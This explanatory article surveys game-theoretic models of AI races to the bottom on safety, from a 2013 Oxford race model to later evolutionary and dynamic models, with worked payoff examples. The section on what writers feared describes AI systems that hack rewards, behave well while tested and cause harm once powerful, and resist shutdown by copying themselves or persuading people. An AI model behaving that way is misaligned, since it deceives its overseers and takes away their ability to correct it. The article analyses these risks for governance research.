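# Races to the bottom on AI safety in strategy and governance writing, 2013–2019

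## What a race to the bottom on AI safety means

A race to the bottom on AI safety is a process in which competing developers of artificial intelligence (AI) each lower their safety precautions because the others do or might, and all of them end up worse off. The competitors may be companies, research teams or states. The precautions include testing a system before release, studying how it might fail or do harm, delaying release until the evidence is available, and dropping a project that cannot meet safety standards. These take time and money, so a developer who skimps on them can finish sooner.

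A small group of researchers, most of them at a handful of institutions, developed the idea between 2013 and 2019. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013) presented the first formal model. It came from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The institute later housed the Center for the Governance of AI, directed by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. In Cambridge, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote about rivalry between states. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield 2019), written at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later released ChatGPT, dealt with competition between companies. Many of these researchers knew and thanked one another.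 They all thought racing was dangerous, but it takes some care to establish whether each of them meant that a race might make accidents more likely or that it might end with humans losing control of their own future.

### From company charters to AI developers

The phrase "race to the bottom" grew out of arguments about American company law. An American company can register in one state and do business in others, and the state where it registers collects the fees. In the 1890s New Jersey loosened its rules and kept its charges low to attract registrations. New York reluctantly followed. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, reasoning that the company would otherwise go to New Jersey. By 1904 the seven largest American trusts all held New Jersey charters. West Virginia also profited from registrations until 1901, when it raised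 its annual taxes and lost its popularity with companies.

Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court told this history in a 1933 dissent and called the contest a race "not of diligence but of laxity". In his account, the industrial states dropped the old restrictions because they concluded it was futile to insist on them while a neighbour offered easier terms, not because they had come to think the restrictions were bad. The law professor William Cary revived the argument in 1974, and other writers extended the phrase "race to the bottom" to taxes, labour law and environmental rules.

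Scholars disagree about whether such races happen. In *Delaware's Competition*, Roe (2003) described whether competition between states runs to the top or to the bottom as one of corporate law's enduring issues. He argued that the main pressure on Delaware, which eventually won most of the large companies, came from the federal government and not from other states. The evidence on labour standards and public spending is also mixed. Some economists have found that poorer countries compete more by enforcing their labour laws weakly than by rewriting them. Anyone who claims that a particular competition is a race to the bottom therefore has to show that the conditions for one hold.

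Shulman and Armstrong (2011) made an early case that the conditions for a race to the bottom hold for AI. They argued that an accidental AI disaster would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go to the winner. Each competitor would therefore have a reason to choose speed over safety when the two conflicted. They added that the powers with the most optimistic estimates of the risk, or the most cavalier attitude to it, would be most likely to take the lead. Two years later, with Bostrom, they used the phrase "race to the bottom" for a ratchet in which each team trims its precautions slightly in response to the others.

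The term's meaning changed slightly when it moved from company law to AI. New Jersey relaxed the rules it imposed on others to raise revenue, whereas an AI developer relaxes its own precautions to save time. Writers now use both senses. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that competition between the United States and China risks a race to the bottom on both safety practices and their regulation.

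### An example with two firms

Four ideas from economics and game theory recur throughout this literature, and one example with made-up figures can explain them. Two companies, Alder and Birch, are building the same kind of AI system. Each can test it carefully or cut the testing and save several months. The first to release will earn 100 million dollars, the second 20 million. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first and can expect 60 million. If only one cuts testing, it will certainly come first. A company that cuts testing also loses 30 million on average, because a poorly tested system may bring lawsuits and drive customers away. The table shows what each company can expect, in millions of dollars.

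| | Birch tests | Birch cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests** | Alder 60, Birch 60 | Alder 20, Birch 70 |
| **Alder cuts** | Alder 70, Birch 20 | Alder 30, Birch 30 |

If Birch tests, Alder earns 60 by testing and 70 by cutting. If Birch cuts, Alder earns 20 by testing and 30 by cutting. Cutting is better by 10 in both cases, and Birch can reason the same way, so both cut and each expects 30. This outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own. The top left corner, where both test, is not an equilibrium, because either company could gain 10 by cutting instead.

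Yet both companies would prefer that corner, where each expects twice as much. They face a *collective action problem*, in which all would gain if all cooperated but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Askell and colleagues use a table of the same shape, with letters in place of numbers, and count a company as cooperating if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level. They write that the slide could begin when one company cuts that investment, which raises its own expected place in the race and lowers everyone else's, giving the others a reason to cut as well. A company can also cut before it sees a rival do so, based on what it expects its rivals to do.

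The trap depends on the *first-mover advantage*, the extra gain from being first to build or release a technology. Here that is 80 million, the gap between first and second place. A company that cuts safety moves from certain defeat to an even chance of winning, or from an even chance to certain victory. Either step is worth half the gap, 40 million, and costs 30 million. If second place paid 50 million instead of 20 million, half the gap would be 25 million, less than the cost, and neither company would cut safety.

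The size of the gap in AI therefore matters, but Askell and colleagues admit that they cannot settle it. A leader can protect its lead with patents or secrecy, make it expensive for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers first. But a follower can borrow from the leader's research, learn from its mistakes about the market, and wait for regulations to become clearer. Some studies of other industries conclude that followers often end up doing better. So the three authors present their work as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

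The remaining idea is the *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who acts. The 30 million in the example covers only the harm that comes back to the company. Suppose that a badly tested system also does an average of 200 million of damage to people who never bought it. The table omits this damage, and neither company has a financial reason to consider it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. If a court made Alder and Birch each pay even 15 million of the 200 million, cutting would cost each company 45 million and gain it 40 million, so both would go back to testing.

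Externalities also explain why people outside the industry should care about a race to the bottom on safety, since they lose along with the competitors. Two shops in a price war also have a collective action problem, because both would earn more if they stopped, but their customers benefit and the law forbids the shops from agreeing to stop.

### What the writers feared from advanced AI

People first wrote about AI races because they feared a system far more capable than humans, with goals its makers did not intend, which is a very different concern from lawsuits and faulty brakes.

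The argument about capability is that if AI systems could replace people in almost every field, including AI research, they could design their own successors, and progress might speed up enormously. Writers call this an intelligence explosion, and the system it ends in a superintelligence. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that a country only a few months behind might then be many technological generations behind, and that the leader's first-mover advantage might be great enough to let it disarm even a rival with nuclear weapons.

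The argument about goals concerns *alignment*, which means that an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways it can fail. Designers may specify the wrong objective, as the sorcerer's apprentice did. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system earns rewards that stand in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect them. This training also rewards behaviour without revealing the goals behind it, so systems with quite different goals can behave equally well until circumstances change.

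A misaligned system can be dangerous without being hostile. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and protection against attack, so a wide range of systems would have reason to seek both. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that many such systems could appear benevolent while weak and under test, then do great harm once powerful. In 2011 this rested on argument alone, but by 2026 Rendall and colleagues could report that leading AI systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response. The extent of the danger remains uncertain. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found no grounds for extreme confidence either that power-seeking by misaligned systems poses a large risk to human existence or that it poses none.

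Shulman and Armstrong thought it very probable that developers could avoid these risks if they had abundant time and made a careful, centralised effort, since they could give up a dangerous line of work for a safer one. A race might not leave them time to switch. Developers in a race would also gain an advantage from choices that make supervision difficult. For example, more computing power lets a system run faster or in many more copies, which speeds up progress, but people cannot follow in detail what thousands of fast copies are doing.

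### Three meanings of losing control

"Loss of control" has no settled definition. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the definitions in use and found that some are based on the loss of reliable direction or oversight, and others on the lack of any clear path to regaining control. Some cover failures that already happen, while others cover only highly advanced systems. Distinguishing three meanings helps when reading the literature on races.

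In a *sudden loss of control*, the superintelligence scenario, a very capable system with the wrong goals escapes human direction or takes power in one episode. The loss might be impossible to reverse. Rendall and colleagues argue that such a system would have a strong incentive to prevent anyone from switching it off, and could do so by spreading copies of itself or persuading people to leave it on.

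*Operators losing command of a particular system* is a much more ordinary event. For example, the crew of an autonomous weapon cannot stop it in time, or a trading program sells before anyone can intervene. The harm can be immense even if the machine is quite stupid and has no tendency to seek power. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. An AI system in that role might miss something a human officer would grasp, or an adversary might trick it. Even then, people have lost command of only one machine, and they still control the institutions around it, if those institutions survive.

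In *gradual loss of control*, humans lose influence without any such event. Competitive pressure reduces their influence step by step, even though each system does what its operator asks. For example, a company might hand its purchasing to an AI system because its rivals have done so and now react faster. It might then hand over pricing, then hiring, then strategy. After some years, its directors would be approving plans they could no longer judge. They could take the decisions back at any time, but the company would then fall behind competitors that did not. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) proposed studying structure as a source of risk alongside accidents and misuse, and observed that a technology can have far-reaching bad effects while it behaves "just as intended".

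Official usage does not always cover this last meaning. The current international scientific assessment of AI lists loss of control among the risks from malfunctions, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That category fits a system that evades its overseers, but it hardly fits the company in the example, where every system works.

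### Three questions about any account of a race

Two authors who both warn that racing will end in disaster can mean almost entirely different things by "racing". Three questions show where they differ.

The disaster in a race to the bottom may be a lost market, injury to customers and bystanders, a war, human extinction, or a world in which people live on but no longer decide anything important. A mathematical model may represent the disaster only as a probability, so readers have to look in the surrounding text to learn what kind of disaster it is. Who suffers the disaster also affects the remedy, because a company that bears the damage itself has a reason to be careful that a company with distant victims lacks.

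Harms from AI can be sorted by whether a system must fail, meaning behave in a way nobody intended, for the harm to happen. By this test, a sudden takeover by a misaligned system is an accident, like a car crash but on the largest possible scale. Gradual loss of control does not require such a failure, and neither does a war that people start because AI has upset the balance of power.

If engineers solved alignment without slowing development, and every system did exactly what its operator asked, developers would have no precautions left to skimp on. An author worried only about skimping could then stop worrying, but one who feared what competitors would do with obedient systems could not.

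In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong mainly feared accidental extinction, which would require a system to fail and which perfect safety would prevent. But they also noted that a single state might use an intelligence explosion to make its own power permanent, with lasting totalitarianism as one possible result, and a perfectly obedient system would serve that purpose very well.

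## The 2013 race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Shulman and Armstrong presented a prose argument about AI races in 2011. In October 2013, they and Bostrom turned it into a game-theoretic model in an eight-page paper, and a journal version followed in *AI & Society* in 2016. They examined how the danger of a race depends on how much the teams mind losing to one another, how many teams there are, how much skill matters relative to cutting corners, and what the teams know about each other. To their surprise, according to the abstract, the danger increases as the teams know more. The paper's formulas support a weaker claim, which later models have changed further.

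### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and an upper limit μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Suppose one team has a capability of 1.4 and its only rival has 1.0. If both choose complete safety, the stronger team wins by 0.4 to 0. If the weaker team cuts its safety to 0.5 and the other does not respond, the weaker team wins by 0.5 to 0.4.

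The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. In the example, the chance of disaster would be 50 percent. The losers' precautions make no difference because the losers never switch on their AIs.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

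The limit μ sets how much capability matters relative to safety. A team that abandons every precaution adds 1 to its score. If μ is 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ by more than 1, so cutting safety seldom changes the winner. If μ is 0.1, a cut of 0.1 in safety outweighs any advantage in capability.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues calculate only this equilibrium, though they suggest that real teams might reach it by a gradual ratchet.

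### When no team knows its own strength

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman solve the game for three states of knowledge. In the simplest, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead to it.

Since all n teams know the same things, they should all choose the same safety level s, and each then has a 1 in n chance of winning. To find s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

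The team gains by winning races it would otherwise have narrowly lost. Its score rises by ε, and because capabilities are spread evenly over a range of length μ, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's success, worth (1 − e)s to the team, with its own, worth s. The difference is es, so the expected gain is ε × es/μ.

The added risk hurts the team in races it would have won anyway. It wins 1/n of the time, and each of these wins now carries an extra ε chance of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n.

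At the equilibrium the gain and the loss balance, since otherwise the team would change its safety level. Setting es/μ equal to 1/n gives:

s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more, and the teams choose complete safety. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en, and zero otherwise.

When enmity is 1 and μ is 2, two teams are perfectly safe. Three teams choose a safety level of two thirds, for a 33 percent risk, and five teams choose 0.4, for a 60 percent risk. Adding teams raises the risk because a team that seldom wins has little to lose by making its wins more dangerous.

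### When teams know more

Under *private information*, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability x then chooses a safety level that depends on x. The same balancing of gain and loss leads to the equation e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is a straight line:

s = x/(en − e + 1)

A team's safety level cannot exceed 1. Strong teams take more care than weak ones because they expect to win and so have more to lose from a disaster. The strongest team still wins, because its extra caution reduces its advantage without eliminating it.

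Under *public information*, every team knows every capability, and only the gap between the strongest team and the runner-up matters. If the gap is Δ (delta) and the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to s − Δ to draw level. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader chose a higher level of safety, the runner-up would do better to lower its own and overtake, so the leader goes no higher than Δ/e. If the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the same gap allows a safety level of 0.6. A leader that is ahead by e or more can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

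Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might turn out to have gives the overall risk.

| What teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

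### Whether more knowledge means more danger

Suppose there are two teams (n = 2), with an enmity e of 1 and μ of 2. With no information, en is 2, which equals μ, so the risk is zero. With private information, en − e + 1 is also 2, and the risk is 2²/(3 × 2²), or one third. With public information, the risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or five twelfths. The risk therefore rises from 0 to 33 to 42 percent as the teams learn more, as the abstract claims.

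Halving both numbers makes enmity 0.5 and μ 1. The risk with no information is still zero. With private information, en − e + 1 is 1.5, so the risk is 1 − 2/(3 × 1.5), or 56 percent. With public information, the risk is again 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 42 percent. In this case, teams that already know their own strength become safer when they learn their rival's. The next table adds two more cases.

| Two teams | No information | Private | Public |
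|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues therefore overstate their result in the abstract, where they write that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Complete ignorance is always safest in their model. But they qualify the abstract's claim in the body of the report, noting that public information can be safer than private information when both μ and enmity are low.

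The bottom row of the table shows why. With public information, a quarter of these races have a gap of at least 0.5, and the leader in those races takes every precaution. With private information, even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only two thirds, because it does not know how far behind its rival is.

When capability matters a great deal, the comparison reverses, and public information is more dangerous than private information. Under private information, only weak teams take risks, so a disaster requires a weak winner, which happens only if every team is weak. The chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. Under public information, a disaster requires only that the runner-up be close behind, and the chance of that shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, both risks are 27 percent when μ is 5/3, and public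 information is more dangerous when μ is higher.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore cautiously suggested encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They added that secrecy can damage the trust that agreements need. Anyone following this advice would need to know which side of the crossing point a real race was on, but the model offers no way to measure μ or e. Its percentages show how the risks compare under stated assumptions and are not forecasts.

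### More teams and less enmity

Adding teams raises the risk under public information, and also under no information once the risk is above zero. Under private information, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. For example, with private information, enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. With μ at 6, the same change lowers it from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

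Adding teams has two opposing effects on safety. A team of given strength takes less care when it has more rivals. With capability 1, for example, it chooses a safety level of 0.67 against one opponent and 0.33 against four. But the best of five teams is likely to be stronger than the best of two, and stronger teams take more care. When μ is high, a field of five will almost always contain at least one team strong enough to be safe. Under public information this protection disappears, because the runner-up also tends to be closer to the leader in a larger field. With μ at 6, the risk under public information rises from 8 percent with two teams to 19 percent with five.

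Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge. They did not recommend splitting teams up, which would help only in very specific situations and would require the new teams to forget what they knew about each other. In most later models, including one by Gan (2026) in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, more competitors also mean more danger. None of this work settles what a monopolist would do with its AI.

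Less enmity between teams lowers the risk of disaster under all three states of knowledge. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues proposed building trust between nations and groups, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. A contract might have some of the same effect. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, a promise by AI developers to give a large share of any enormous profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added such a promise to the 2013 model.

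Suppose every firm pledges a share τ of the prize to good causes, and let d measure how much a firm dislikes that use of the money, on the same scale as enmity. Winning safely is then worth 1 − τd instead of 1, and the difference between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. The firms therefore behave as if their enmity were e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

With an enmity of 1, a pledge of half the prize and d = 0.4, effective enmity falls to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. For two firms with μ = 2 and public information, this lowers the risk of disaster from 42 to 28 percent. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.40, even though the winner gives away half the prize, because disaster is less likely.

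Bova and colleagues found that firms gain from joining the clause under a wide range of conditions, and gain most when the race is most dangerous. To bring everyone in, they suggest that the clause take effect only once all competitors have signed. Enforcement is harder, because a firm that wins on this scale might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money. Bova and colleagues reply that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit themselves, but that incentive does not itself provide an enforcement mechanism.

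### What the disaster is

Armstrong and colleagues cite arguments that the first true AIs could be extremely powerful, and dangerous unless people control them carefully. They also mention research on "friendly AI" with values compatible with human ones. But they write that "we won't go that far", and assume only that a disaster has some probability, which rises as the winning team takes fewer precautions. They say the model also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

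Bova and colleagues describe the disaster in the 2013 report as existential. The report does not say so, though this is a natural guess given the literature it cites and its authors' other work. Bova and colleagues also point out that the mathematics requires only that the disaster be equally bad for every competitor. Their example is an accident after which governments ban the technology completely, leaving every firm with nothing.

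The model therefore shows how a race could make a sudden loss of control more likely, if that is the disaster in question, but it would be the same if the disaster were a ruined industry. It does exclude gradual loss of control, because complete safety reduces the risk of disaster to zero, however bitter the rivalry. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants counts as a success even if everyone else loses influence. The model accounts for such harm only through enmity, since at an enmity of 1 a rival's working AI is as bad for the other teams as a disaster. But Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as a reason teams cut safety, and do not add the harm to the losers to the risk they calculate.

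The assumption that a disaster hits all competitors equally also affects how they behave. A team's caution doesn't protect it from the winner's carelessness if it loses. The assumption makes sense for human extinction, but less sense for a faulty product, where lawsuits and lost customers would give the firm at fault an extra reason for caution. The model also leaves out externalities, so harm to people outside the race doesn't affect how much safety the teams choose.

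### Racing for a prize not worth winning

In the 2013 model, some team always builds AI. No team can abandon the project, and the payoffs don't include a value for a world where AI is never built. The model therefore cannot show whether all the competitors would prefer that world.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. They also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm until the number of firms passes a critical level. The expected value then becomes negative, but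 the firms still race.

Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. This extends the reasoning of the 2013 model, in which teams share a disaster equally and so get no reward for being careful, to the decision to leave the race, which also goes unrewarded. It might also explain why heads of AI companies call for regulation while they invest billions in the technology they warn about. If common rules relieve the pressure on all of them, a firm can want the rules for selfish reasons.

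Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it reduces the danger when there are fewer firms than the critical number and increases it when there are more. In a market with few firms, a government that restricted computing power could therefore make the outcome worse by leaving developers with less to spend on safety.

### When luck can decide the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if it leads by only a thousandth of a point, but research is seldom so predictable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the original set-up for a race between two states but lets the weaker performer win by luck. A number m, which the paper calls decisiveness, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A lead of 0.5 gives a state a 73 percent chance when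 m is 2 and more than 99 percent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 version.

Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information, but the comparison between private and public information now depends on luck as well as on enmity and μ. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is the more dangerous of the two only when small leads decide the race, which further weakens the 2013 abstract's claim. In a public race, states that know they are nearly level cut safety because a small gain in performance would decide the winner. If luck plays a large part, such a gain helps little, and both states quickly become more careful. A state that does not know how close its rival is has less reason to adjust.

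Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the result with three historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, when it was only slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower hurried a delayed American satellite programme that he had previously given low priority. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind in long-range missiles and rushed to build them; by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases make the model's logic easier to picture, but they are weak evidence for it because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. It is also hard to say what shared disaster the satellite race risked.

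Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also relaxed the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. Projects usually run a series of tests, and the eventual loser can cause a disaster during one of them. If the two states' precautions matter equally and enmity is 1, each state with no information about capabilities chooses half as much safety as before, unless its incentives for caution were already more than enough to make it choose complete safety. It chooses less because part of the benefit of its caution now goes to its rival.

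### When competitors can wait and learn

In the 2013 model, each team chooses a safety level once and never learns anything that might change it. A real developer might become much more careful after an alarming test, or might wait a year and find out how to make its system safe. Several later models spread the race over time, including a 2019 model by Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts in which the race runs over many rounds.

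*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that can either use a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. In the 2013 model with public information, a close race is always more dangerous than one with a clear leader. In the 2022 model, the effect depends on how the state that is behind behaves. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on the risky technology to gain an advantage. Catching up then removes its need to gamble, which lowers the shared risk.

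Their model also casts doubt on the natural assumption that safer technology makes for a safer race. Suppose that two states have both refrained from using the most powerful version of a weapon because it is too likely to go wrong. If engineers then make that version somewhat safer, the states may be tempted to use it, even though it is still more dangerous than what they used before. This *risk compensation* can cancel part of the benefit of safety research, or even reverse it.

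### When competitors can slow down

A team in the 2013 model can learn how strong its rival is, but it cannot watch what the rival does and respond. In two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, firms can watch and respond to their rivals as the race unfolds. In both papers, secrecy causes harm that the 2013 model could not show.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology until they choose to stop for good. While either continues, a disaster may end the profits of both. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival has nothing to gain from going on alone. If firms are too slow to learn that a rival has stopped, whichever stops first loses by falling behind while the other carries on unaware. Racing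 forever can then be an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster.

Faster detection does not always help, however. If each firm strongly suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, rational firms race until disaster strikes. At an intermediate level of trust, firms may either stop immediately or race endlessly. A moderate improvement in transparency can then make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting to see whether its rival stops first. Both firms then prefer to wait, and the equilibrium in which both stop early disappears unless detection becomes faster still.

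In the second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down, pause and speed up again. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and the risk of disaster appears when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. *Pacing* means developing no faster than safety knowledge allows. Whether firms pace depends on how dangerous racing is, measured by a single rate of disaster called the effective hazard.

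In one of the paper's examples, safety improves at half the firms' top speed. Profits grow at a rate of 2 for each unit of a firm's own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 for each unit of its rival's. If both firms slow from top speed to half speed, each gives up growth of 0.5, half of 2 − 1. A firm that slows alone gives up 1, half of 2. These two losses are the thresholds for the effective hazard. Below 0.5, lasting restraint between evenly matched firms is impossible. Above 1, racing at top speed regardless is no longer an equilibrium, since even a firm with a reckless rival would gain by slowing down for a while. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

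Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. AI companies develop models internally before releasing them, so a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can speed up unseen. If models are released six months after development and the safe pace is half the top speed, the cheating firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is below a certain limit, so firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator report on their unreleased models. The 2013 formulas favour secrecy when enmity is high and capability matters. Firms that kept their capabilities secret for this reason would be unable to see whether rivals were keeping to the slower pace, and would resume racing too late for the threat of it to deter cheating. The delay makes no difference at the extremes, because firms race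 when the danger is low enough even if they can see everything, and can keep to a safe pace when it is high enough without seeing anything.

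## The 2019 evolutionary model of Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models think several moves ahead, but real developers may simply copy competitors who seem to be doing well. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, who worked in computing and AI departments in England, Portugal and Belgium, modelled a race between developers of this kind in *To regulate or not* (2019). They asked when developers would skip safety precautions and when regulation would improve matters. They found that developers may skip precautions even if they alone bear the harm from their disasters, and that regulation sometimes leaves developers worse off.

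### Strategies that spread by imitation

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population when successful ones multiply. A strategy's success depends on how common the others are. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) traces the field to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to explain contests between animals.

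The 2019 model has a population of 100 teams, whose strategies spread by imitation rather than inheritance. Occasionally, a team compares its payoff with another team's and may adopt that team's strategy. At the model's usual setting, it copies a team with an equal payoff half the time, a team with a payoff 10 higher 73 percent of the time, and a team with a payoff 50 higher almost always. Very rarely, a team tries a strategy at random, so abandoned strategies can return. The model calculates the share of time that each strategy prevails in the long run.

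### The rules of the race

Teams race in pairs over W steps. In each round, each team chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. A SAFE team pays a cost c for precautions and advances one step, while an UNSAFE team pays nothing and advances s > 1 steps. The two teams also share a market worth b each round, in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish wins a prize B, and they split it if they tie.

In the main example, W is 100, s is 1.5, c is 1, b is 4 and B is 10,000. A team that always plays SAFE takes 100 rounds to finish, and one that always plays UNSAFE takes about 67.

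A disaster in this model is a personal setback in which an unsafe team loses everything it has earned. Its probability is p for a team that never takes precautions, and falls in proportion to how often the team takes them. If p is 60 percent, a team that plays UNSAFE in half its rounds has a 30 percent chance of disaster. A team that always plays SAFE has no chance of disaster, whatever its opponent does.

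Someone may also expose an unsafe team, which then earns nothing from the market in that round. Han and colleagues treat this as a simple form of regulation. Exposure hardly matters in a short race with a large prize, because the team can still win.

Each team follows one of three strategies: always play SAFE, always play UNSAFE, or be *conditionally safe*, which means starting with SAFE and then copying the opponent's previous move.

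### Two thresholds

Han and colleagues measure success by average earnings per round. Suppose p is 60 percent and nobody exposes unsafe teams. Two safe teams racing each other each earn half the prize over 100 rounds, or 50 per round, plus 1 per round from the market after costs. An unsafe team racing a safe one wins the whole prize in 67 rounds, or 150 per round, plus 2.4 from the market. It has a 40 percent chance of keeping these earnings, so its expected earnings are 61 per round. The table shows a team's expected earnings per round.

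| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Always unsafe** | 61 | 31 |

Alder and Birch faced the same dilemma. A team earns more by being unsafe whether its opponent is safe or unsafe, yet two unsafe teams earn 31 each when they could have earned 51 each by both being safe.

To find how much risk it takes to change this, ignore the market, which is tiny compared with the prize. Two safe teams each earn B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p, so each earns (1 − p)sB/(2W). Safety is better for the group when 1 is greater than (1 − p)s, which means:

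p > 1 − 1/s

Whether safety spreads is a separate matter. Imagine that half the teams are safe and half unsafe. A safe team earns B/(2W) against its own kind and nothing against an unsafe team, so it averages B/(4W). An unsafe team earns (1 − p)sB/W against a safe team and half as much against another unsafe one, so it averages 3(1 − p)sB/(4W). Safe teams come out ahead when 1 is greater than 3s(1 − p), or:

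p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The factor of 3 appears because an unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and half the prize against an unsafe one, while a safe team wins half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. In a large population, the same condition determines whether a single safe team is more likely to convert an unsafe population than a single unsafe team is to convert a safe one.

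When s is 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. The simulations match these thresholds, with unsafe teams dominating when p is 60 percent and safe teams dominating when it is 90 percent.

The evolutionary approach also predicts an outcome in some cases with more than one Nash equilibrium. At a risk of 70 percent, a team that turned unsafe in a safe population would earn 46 instead of 51, so universal safety is an equilibrium. Universal unsafe behaviour is also an equilibrium, because a lone safe team would earn almost nothing. Imitation favours unsafe behaviour, even though everyone would prefer safety.

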